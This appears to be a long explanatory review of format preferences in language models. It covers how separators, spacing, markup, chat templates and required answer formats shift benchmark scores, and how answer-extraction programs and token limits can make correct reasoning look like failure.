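# Format preferences in language models: where they come from, why they are hard to predict, and how to report them for each model

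## What is a format preference, and in what sense is it hidden?

A language model's performance on a task can change when only the formatting of the request or the answer changes. *Format* here means surface form: spacing, separators, casing, labels and markup. A model has a *format preference* if it performs better with one format than with another that has the same meaning.

Take a classification task from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The model gets a short passage and has to name the kind of stereotype it involves: gender, profession, race or religion. Here is one layout for the prompt, the text that goes into the model:

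```
passage:[text]
answer:[text]
```

And here is another:

```
passage [text]
answer [text]
```

A person would treat the prompts with and without colons as the same request. Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, scored 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so the model systematically favored wrong labels when the colons were present. This is an extreme case from an old model, and most formatting changes have far smaller effects.

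### From text to tokens and back

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can become different tokens.

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, and a token that includes this space is called a *leading-space token*. These tokenizers therefore store common words twice, once with the space and once without. Land and Meister (2026) illustrate this in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* with "to be or not to be", where the first and second "to" are different tokens in cl100k, one of OpenAI's tokenizers. Each has its own embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model), and training adjusts the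 two separately. With capitalized forms, one word can have up to six entries. The forms with and without a space may also be split differently. For example, "together" may be a single token after a space but split into "to" and "gether" without one.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that chat models, like all models of this type, only continue a sequence of tokens.

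The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a "base" model. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more probable. At every stage, some formats appear more often than others in the text the model is trained on.

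Fine-tuning on conversations requires turning each conversation into one long string. A *chat template* does this by wrapping system messages (standing instructions), user messages and assistant messages in fixed markup before the model reads them. The markup is a convention and can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face's example is two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One puts instruction tags around each user message, while the other, Zephyr, marks every turn with the speaker's role. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markup. An earlier post, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), described the usual result of a mismatch as "severe, silent performance degradation". It is silent because the model still answers. Sebastian Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* lists typical symptoms, including echoing the user, ignoring the system message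 and stopping in the wrong place.

Users can also put *few-shot examples*, or solved cases, in a prompt before the real question. In the stereotype task, Llama-2-7B's prompt included one example in the same format as the question, so changing the format changed both.

*Constrained decoding* acts on the answer instead. At each step, software blocks every token that would break a required output grammar and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the model gives token *x* the probability p(*x*), then after constraining:

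p′(*x*) = p(*x*) / Z if the grammar allows *x*, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and the model assigns these invented probabilities: 0.50 to "5" with a leading space, 0.30 to "3" with a leading space, 0.04 to a bare "3" and 0.02 to a bare "5". A grammar that allows only leading-space digits yields 5, while one that allows only bare digits yields 3. The user sees a digit either way. Hamilton and Mimno (2025) report a real case in *Lost in Space*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how similar "train" and "underground" are, always taking the most probable token, and the rating changed when the permitted digits had a leading space.

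*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining a model's output to a grammar removes only invalid outputs, and should not hurt performance, when the prompt and the expected answer format both agree with the grammar. A space can unintentionally break that condition, because a request for "a number from 1 to 5" doesn't specify whether a space comes before the number.

### Reading, answering and writing unasked

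People use "the format a model likes" for three different things.

One kind of format preference concerns input, the format in which a model *reads* a task best. Examples include the colons in the stereotype task and the choice between writing a prompt in plain text and writing it in Markdown, a light markup for headings, lists and code. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown and the data notations JSON and YAML as prompt formats for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no format was always best.

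The format in which a model *answers* best concerns its output, which can change format while the question stays fixed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had ten models answer in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and compared each result with the same model's free-form answers. They define the *format tax* as free-form performance minus performance under the required format. Among the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the format that lowered performance most depended on the model and the task.

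A model may also have a *format habit*, a format it writes when nobody has asked for it. A common one is to wrap output in a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines made of backticks that mark off a block of code. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, reports fences around JSON in most early calls. After the developers added an explicit ban to the prompt, fences still appeared in roughly 20–30% of calls. They attribute this to training data full of fenced code, which is plausible but not tested by experiment. Larger models have the habit as well. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write Markdown documents containing code. When the prompt didn't specify whether to add an outer fence, the models wrapped 37% of their replies in one.

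One request can involve all three: a Markdown prompt, a required JSON answer, and an unrequested code fence around the JSON. Evidence about one does not settle the others. A model that reads Markdown prompts well may still reason worse when it has to answer in Markdown. A habit is at most a hint about which output format works best. Hamilton and Mimno noticed that models usually begin an answer with whitespace by default, and they recommend allowing this because accuracy rose when the answer tokens included the whitespace. No comparable evidence supports the code fences in the mobile app, where their known effect was to interfere with the program that read the JSON.

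Such a program can also make a habit look like a preference, because it marks a correct answer wrong if it cannot find the answer inside a fence. *Parseability*, the share of outputs from which the program can extract an answer, therefore needs separate attention. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers four models, seven tasks and five ways of wrapping the request, found that parseability strongly mediated the differences in accuracy.

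### Which format wins, and by how much

A preference has a direction. *Format sensitivity* is a matter of size: how much a model's results vary across formats of the same meaning. The usual measure is the *spread*, which Sclar and colleagues define for one model, one task and a set of formats as

spread = best score − worst score.

Models can share a format preference but differ widely in its strength. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared accuracy with and without constrained decoding on three open models, and all three did better without the constraint. Constrained decoding lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop is small enough to ignore when deploying the Qwen model, but not the Llama model.

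Two models can have the same spread but opposite preferences. An average over both would show no effect of format, although each model has a clear preference.

A format preference also depends on the task. In one example from Sclar and colleagues, changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals raised accuracy from 37.2% to 44.1%. On another task, accuracy was 61.4% with the capitalized labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" and 71.4% with the lowercase ones. A claim that a model "prefers capitals" would be wrong for one of these tasks, so a report of a preference needs to name the task, or at least the range of tasks, for which it holds.

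### The argument for publishing preferences

The case for treating format preferences as something to publish runs in four steps:

1. Training leaves a model with format preferences, because it meets some formats more often than others.
2. These preferences do not show in the text that a user sees.
3. They differ between models, so experience with one model is a poor guide to the next.
4. Someone should therefore measure them for each model and publish the results.

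Hamilton and Mimno tested eight open-weight models on short rating and classification tasks. They concluded that users may unintentionally push a model out of its "comfort zone" by choosing an output pattern that fits badly with its pre-training or fine-tuning. They want developers and user communities to provide guidance as new models come out.

Each step could be wrong independently of the others. The claim about training is causal, but Hamilton and Mimno say they have no conclusive evidence of a causal link between particular token representations and performance. They also leave open whether proprietary models behave the same way. A measured preference is useful whatever produced it, but the cause matters more for prediction. If exposure during training explains preferences, someone who knows the training data might be able to predict them without testing every format.

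The claim that models differ matters more, because if all models ranked formats alike, one style guide would be enough and we wouldn't need a record for each model. Sclar and colleagues found that format performance correlates only weakly between models, and suggest that formats "may not be inherently good or bad". They tested models from 2023 or earlier.

Even if the first three claims hold, the recommendation makes sense only if the effects are large enough to matter and publishing results takes less work than having every user run a test. Lee and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the effects are large enough. Three newer closed models in their study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing on average when the prompt merely asked for a structured format. On the work involved, Sclar and colleagues grant that someone building a system can validly settle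 on a single format that works well enough. They recommend that researchers who compare models report a range of scores across plausible formats, rather than a list of favorite formats.

### Hidden from whom?

"Hidden" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some differences are invisible on screen. Hamilton and Mimno note that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer has two tokens for "culture", number 70905 without a leading space and number 7829 with one, which look identical to a person when decoded into text. Software that applies a chat template and then tokenizes the result separately may insert a duplicate start or end marker. Raschka notes that this can change a model's behavior even though the decoded prompt looks almost the same. Requests to commercial models also contain tokens that the user never types, such as those marking message roles and boundaries, which OpenAI's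 counting tool counts.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for effects of such look-alikes. They put brackets around certain words in news articles and told open models to replace only those words. Sometimes a model returned the same word, spelled with different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models treat two encodings of one word as two words. Some cases may have a simpler explanation. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word and dropped the bracket could produce the leading-space token without treating it as a replacement.

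The colons in the stereotype task are hidden in a weaker sense, because anyone can see them but not their effect. Printing the tokens exposes a duplicated marker or a missing space, but finding the colons' effect requires comparing scores.

Other facts are *undocumented by the developer*. Land and Meister modeled their tokenizer design partly on what outsiders had learned about the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models through reverse engineering, with some help from examples that Anthropic had published. The design uses separate codes to mark word boundaries and capitals instead of storing extra copies of whole words. If Claude's tokenizer does something similar, advice about leading spaces based on Llama may not apply to it. Publishing the tokenizer would settle that question, but users would still have to find out which formats work best.

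A preference can also be *unknown even to the developer*. A company that tests its model in only one format per benchmark never sees how results vary across formats, so it has nothing to disclose. Ordinary testing can also miss a model's formatting habits. When a model wraps a whole document in a code fence and the document itself contains fenced code, an inner fence may close the outer one early, leaving the rest of the document outside it as raw text. Lee and Kang found that 38% of complete replies in their main test had correct content but faulty fences. A third of the prompts in that test required an outer fence, so the figure reflects a stress test, not everyday use. They argue that existing benchmarks would have passed these replies because none checks whether nested fences match. Users had already filed bug reports about the problem against tools including OpenAI's ChatKit, Google's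 Gemini CLI and Microsoft's VS Code.

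## How much does the format of a prompt change a model's answers?

The more a model's scores vary between formats, the more a developer misses by testing only one. Sclar and colleagues measured this variation on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats for each. They varied the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, but kept the wording and solved examples the same. They tested three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5, and Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and suitable responses).

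The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but on a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting. The largest spread for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning.

In one case with Llama-2-7B, the only difference was a space after each double colon. With the space, accuracy was 41.8%:

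```
input:: [text]
output:: [text]
```

Without it, accuracy was 61.6%:

```
input::[text]
output::[text]
```

Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a prompt's format at a time. Only 24% of the changes moved accuracy by five percentage points or more when the model had to write out its answer. The share fell to 11% when they instead used the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

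A spread depends only on the best and worst formats, so it can grow but never shrink as researchers add formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. They also searched 320 formats per task, using an algorithm that avoids testing every format in full, and found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama-2-70B, with maximums of 56 and 88. The scoring method does not explain GPT-3.5's smaller spreads, because they scored it on its written answers, which tend to produce larger spreads than the probabilities they used for Llama-2-70B.

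### When the better model becomes the worse one

A spread of a few points can change which of two models scores higher, though it may not matter to someone using only one model. Sclar and colleagues estimated how often a model that beats another by at least two points in one format loses to it by at least two points when both switch to another format. The probability was 14.1% for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and 14.0% for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

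Some of these reversals could be luck, so they ran McNemar's test on each side of every reversal. The test uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the split is too lopsided to be likely by chance. Both results were significant in 76% of the reversals between the two Llama models and 47% of those between Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Multiplying these shares by how often reversals occur shows that one team could report a significant win for model A and another team, using a different format, a significant win for model B about 11% of the time for the first pair and 7% for the second.

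Tools can make comparisons between models even less stable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked six open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same questions in five wordings. On questions about molecules, the accuracy gap between two models typically varied across wordings by 17 points when the models could call a tool through plain text, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result.

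The difference came largely from whether a model called the tool. In one example, Qwen3-8B called it under four wordings and answered correctly each time. The fifth wording put the molecule before the question, and Qwen3-8B tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of its token budget and got the answer wrong. The five wordings differ in more than format, so the 17 points don't measure format sensitivity. Still, a change in layout can have a large effect by changing what a model does before it answers. The effect also depended on the interface. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such widening on the molecule questions when they used the models' own tool-calling format.

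### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Users are more likely to choose between Markdown and JSON than between a single and a double colon. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) rewrote whole prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML for two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The best format for one model could be the worst for another. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the standard GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. The newer of the two GPT-4 versions scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.3% with Markdown.

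Their most dramatic result was on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, where the older GPT-4 version solved 76.2% with plain text and only 22.0% with JSON. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that, with JSON, the model had usually written out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code. With YAML, its next-worst format, it solved 68.3%. The 54-point spread therefore came mostly from a failure to finish the task, and is weak evidence of how well the model could program.

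Comparisons with plain text need some caution. In the example prompts for a task on financial documents, the plain-text version also differs in the order of the instructions and the wording of some of them. The Markdown, JSON and YAML versions match each other more closely.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

On similar tasks, stronger models from 2025 had much smaller spreads than small open models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) reused the kinds of changes that Sclar and colleagues had made. On ten tasks, the average spread was 19.0 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1.

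GPT-4.1's spread across formats was a sixth as large as Qwen 2.5 7B's, although their accuracies were similar, at 62.4% and 60.5%. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, but GPT-4.1's accuracy was too low for that to explain its smaller spread. The two stronger models still sometimes had spreads of 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested ways to make eight open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, less sensitive:

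- *Batch calibration* estimates how much a model leans toward each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that lean. It significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all of them. It assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and it suffered more than any other method when one answer made up 90% of the examples.
- *Template ensembles* average a model's probabilities over several formats. They reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format can drag down the average.
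- *Fine-tuning on varied formats* raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread for only one model. It made another model worse.
- *Sensitivity-aware decoding* penalizes answers that change when random tokens in the prompt change. It ranked last for the quality of its predictions, behind ordinary prompting.

Developers of closed models often hide the probabilities that most of these methods need. A user can still ask the same question in several formats and take the majority answer. This cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but it requires one call per format.

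Some of the remaining sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, the scores of all eight open models varied more across formats when the models had to write an answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and under 2 with probabilities. Difficulty parsing the written answers could explain part of that gap.

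Later studies, with other tasks and other changes, found a similar difference between strong and weak models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added spaces, quotation marks or newlines to the start and end of multiple-choice prompts. With the worst padding, GPT-5 lost an average of 0.8 points and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9, compared with 6.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone does not explain the results, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost 16.5 points and the 4-billion-parameter version lost only 7.2.

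Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models remain sensitive to the form of a prompt. The evidence for the two commercial models comes more from changes inside the text than from padding. Typos, split words and extra spaces between words lowered their scores by 6.5 to 9.3 points. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap in the order, however close the scores, and the changes include typos and paraphrases. Quotation marks and newlines around the prompt changed the rankings most.

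*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on searching files that described a database and then writing queries for it. The descriptions were in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. Average accuracy ranged only from 72.3% to 75.4% across the formats, a difference that chance could explain. But the best format varied by model. Five models did best with YAML, four with Markdown and two with JSON.

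The spread also varied widely between models. It was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had spreads of 12.2 and 1.6 points. Among the five open models, spreads ranged from 9.8 to 20.1 points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest, scoring 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. McMillan ran each test once, so the smallest differences may be noise.

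Format also affected how many tokens models used. The TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML ones, yet models used 38% more tokens with them on average. Each search returned denser text, and some models first tried search patterns that suit more familiar formats. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON, compared with 3 for YAML.

Small spreads are no longer limited to the largest commercial models. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports spreads of 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and 3.7 for Qwen-3.6-27B across five ways of marking off segments of a prompt, although a set of five formats is less likely to include a bad one than the sets of ten or more in other studies. None of the models in these comparisons is among the strongest of late 2026, so it is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess that the trend extends to the strongest models.

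### Many instructions and long documents

Most of the tests so far used short prompts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav varied both the length and the format of prompts given to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Eliav tested each prompt as Markdown, plain text, flowing prose and a table.

The first experiment tested short essays that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a required closing sentence and a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. By 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them in any format, partly because occasional failures add up. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of them in 60% of its attempts when there are ten rules, but in fewer than 2% when there are eighty. Perfect scores are then too rare to use for detecting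 a format effect.

The share of individual rules obeyed is more informative, and format made little difference to it. Markdown and plain text were less than 2.5 points apart in 28 of 30 comparisons. The larger of the two Qwen models did slightly better with plain text for most prompt lengths, including by 4.8 points at 160 rules. For most models, the placement of the rules mattered at least as much as their format. Moving them from the system message to the user's message changed the share by up to 8.7 points, raising it for two models and lowering it for two others.

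Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. With 80 rules, its rate of obeying them was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15.0 points lower with a table. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points. Eliav read the failed responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

The second experiment tested how well models remember a long document. A program generated 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, each with its own facts, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Eliav gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this material and asked about particular entries. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could take versions longer than 128,000 tokens.

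Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, large differences appeared in the two Claude models:

| Model and document length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 48.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 11.7 points |
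| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 20.0 points |

Each percentage is based on 20 questions asked three times each, so one question is worth five points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had spreads of 5.0 and 6.7 points at the two longest lengths, or little more than one question. Haiku's spread of 48 points is nearly ten questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The Haiku result is also odd, and its cause is unknown. The plain-text version differed from the Markdown version only in lacking heading and bold marks, yet Haiku scored 43 points lower on it. Length cannot be the reason, because plain text was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens against 128,000 for the table. The prose version also lacked headings, which might help a model find the right entry, yet it did as well as the table.

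Plain text was the worst format for Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Sonnet 5 at 512,000. Neither of the two rankings Eliav preregistered matched the results. The Sonnet 5 result partly reflects the model's willingness to answer, since three-quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information.

When Eliav asked models to confirm false statements about the entries, the models rarely agreed. The highest rate of agreement for any combination of model, format and length was 8.3%. But near the limit of what they could read, they also often declined to answer. Haiku declined in 89.6% of cases at 128,000 tokens, and Sonnet 5 in 78.8% at 512,000. In a separate set of questions about facts missing from the document, no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts.

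The formats that led to the most refusals differed between models. At the longest lengths, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused more often with Markdown and prose than with plain text and tables, while Haiku and the smaller Qwen model did the opposite at shorter lengths. A developer who chose a format by testing short documents would not have seen these refusals.

### Opinions and decisions

Researchers also give models political questionnaires and value surveys, and sometimes treat the answers as evidence of what a model believes. If the answers depend on layout, some of what looks like belief is an effect of the questionnaire's format.

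Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual multiple-choice questions with items from sources such as the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, without giving exact versions. For each question, they measured consistency:

consistency = variants that produce the most common answer / all valid variants.

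Consistency is the share of a question's versions that get the most common answer, so it is 0.75 if three of four versions agree. When only separators, spacing, capitals and similar features changed, average consistency was 0.873 for factual questions and 0.743 for opinion questions. Paraphrasing the instruction changed the answers less, with averages of 0.938 for factual questions and 0.888 for opinion questions.

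Kamal and colleagues suggest that a correct answer anchors the model on factual questions, and that opinion questions have no similar anchor. But their measure treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree", so it does not show how often a new format made a model switch sides.

They report an even larger effect from reordering the options, with consistency falling to 0.485 on factual questions and 0.328 on opinions. The factual figure is surprisingly low, since those questions have known answers. They explain how they matched replaced labels to the original options when scoring, but not how they handled shuffled options. If they compared letters instead of the options behind them, a model that always picked the same option would look inconsistent.

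Format can also change how a model responds to other information. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 everyday choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, such as whether to have a text proofread again before publishing it. Before some of the choices, the model read a fictional report of either failures or successes at other organizations. The report gave no facts about the case the model had to decide.

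They repeated this in six formats. The options had the labels A and B, with or without parentheses. An instruction to reply only with a label was absent, attached to the question, or in the system or developer message. The table shows how much the reports changed the share of less cautious choices, averaged over five open models:

| Reply-only instruction | Labels | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
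|---|---|---|---|
| None | A/B | −8.5 points | +14.8 points |
| None | (A)/(B) | −10.2 points | +21.4 points |
| With the question | A/B | −16.0 points | +19.5 points |
| With the question | (A)/(B) | −24.4 points | +25.4 points |
| System or developer message | A/B | −10.0 points | +20.0 points |
| System or developer message | (A)/(B) | −15.4 points | +28.1 points |

Only the parentheses are a pure change of format, because the instruction also adds words to the prompt. The effect was larger with the parentheses in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 8.4 points, though the confidence intervals are wide. On average, the models moved in the same direction in every format. The three closed models in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, each kept their direction in all six as well. They could still be swayed. After reports of failure, GPT-5.6 Sol made the less cautious choice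 about 50 points less often.

Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, behaved differently. Its average response to reports of failure was almost zero, but Zheng and colleagues found that the response changed direction between some formats. Depending on the format, a researcher could conclude that such reports make the model more cautious or less cautious.

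## Does a required answer format weaken a model's reasoning, or only its score?

A benchmark score depends on the program that extracts the answers as well as on the model. In one test from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and three programs extracted the final answers from the same saved text. The model scored 90.4% when the program took the last number in each output, 87.9% when it looked for a number after a conventional marker, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

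Accuracy can therefore drop under a required format because the model reasoned worse, because it put a correct answer where the program did not search, or because it ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

### Right answers marked wrong

In one example from *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 an exam question and told it to put only the final answer in bold. The model answered correctly but got the bolding wrong, so an automatic scorer could miss the answer.

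They try to correct for such cases with a formula:

estimated accuracy = share of outputs that are correct and in the right format / share of outputs in the right format.

If 40% of outputs follow the format and 30% of all outputs both follow it and are correct, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The formula assumes that the model is right equally often when it ignores the format, which may not be true. After this correction, Mistral-7B scored 58.7% when it had to answer multiple-choice questions with an option's letter and 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. Random guessing would do far better than 4.2%, so the correction probably misses some right answers.

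Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six benchmarks included science questions, questions about stories and competition math. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, varying the wording and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They compared conventional scoring with a *language-model judge*, a second model that checks whether the response matches the reference answer, given the question.

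The judge made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That must be an error, because 12 scores that far apart have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

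Rankings of the models also became more stable. The table shows how well the rankings under different templates agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
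| NarrativeQA | One open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional scorer gave results as stable as the judge's. It simplified expressions and checked whether two of them were mathematically equivalent. A carefully written program can evidently score answers of that kind well.

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, however, conventional scoring compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, rather than checking a written answer. Switching to a judge therefore changed the model's task as well as the scoring. Seleznyov and colleagues found the reverse, with more variation when the model wrote answers and a program parsed them. Neither way of asking always gives steadier results, and the large drop for Gemma cannot be explained entirely by a program failing to recognize correct answers.

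Hua and colleagues also checked the judge by having three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdict, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest on the story questions, with a kappa of 0.67.

The students' marks also show some real sensitivity to the template. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain these changes. An average can stay almost constant while individual answers change, if gains and losses cancel out. These changes matter little for a leaderboard, but they can matter to someone who needs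 an answer to one particular question.

Some of the multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* required a set phrase containing the chosen option, which is easy to produce, and none required anything like a JSON object. The paper is therefore better evidence about the effects of prompt wording and layout than about the effects of difficult answer formats.

### A code fence and a 24-token limit

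*Format Sensitivity Index* tested answer formats more directly, by changing the wrapper around each question. Each of the five wrappers called for a different format: the bare answer, a JSON object with a single field, labeled lines with markers around them, labeled lines without markers, or some reasoning followed by a final answer line. Four open models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times per wrapper, producing 140,000 outputs. If the scoring program could not extract an answer, it marked the output wrong.

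| Model | Mean spread in accuracy | Mean spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

The two columns rise and fall together. That is partly built into the scoring, because

accuracy = parseability × accuracy among the parsed answers.

When parseability is close to zero, accuracy has to be as well, whatever the model knows. The useful finding is how often parseability collapsed.

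Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, is the clearest case. Of its 7,000 outputs with the JSON wrapper, 85.3% opened with a Markdown code fence, even though the wrapper prohibited Markdown. The program could extract an answer from 2.8% of the outputs, or about 196, and about 49 of those were correct, so Phi-4's accuracy with JSON was 0.7%. But its mean spread of 0.763 means that it averaged about 76% with the best wrapper for each benchmark, so its JSON score is almost no evidence of whether it could answer the questions.

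The code fence is a likely cause of many failures, but it cannot explain all of them. About 14.7% of the outputs did not begin with a fence. Even if every readable output was in this group, at least about 11.9% of all outputs failed without an opening fence.

Another possible cause is the output limit of 24 tokens, or roughly 100 characters of English. A fenced JSON object with a one-letter answer needs about a dozen tokens, so the limit should not have cut it off unless Phi-4 added something else. But a model that followed the other wrapper's instruction to reason first could easily run out of tokens before it reached the answer line.

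A separate experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows how severe this effect can be. Qwen3-8B scored 1.4% on GSM8K with a limit of 16 tokens and 2.3% with 64, and every output hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%, and only 0.2% of outputs hit the limit.

Truncation can also be mistaken for bad reasoning. For numerical questions, the program in *Format Sensitivity Index* took the last number it found as the answer. If the output stopped halfway through a calculation, that number could be an intermediate result, which would count as a readable but wrong answer.

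The 24-token limit did not make every attempt to reason first fail. Qwen-2.5-72B's answers were almost equally readable with all five wrappers, and the reasoning wrapper gave the best accuracy for some combinations of model and benchmark. Some models may have kept their reasoning to a few words or skipped it. The study recorded output lengths but does not report truncation rates, so the share of failures due to the limit is unknown. It measured whether a model could give a readable answer within 24 tokens, which is a narrower skill than following a format.

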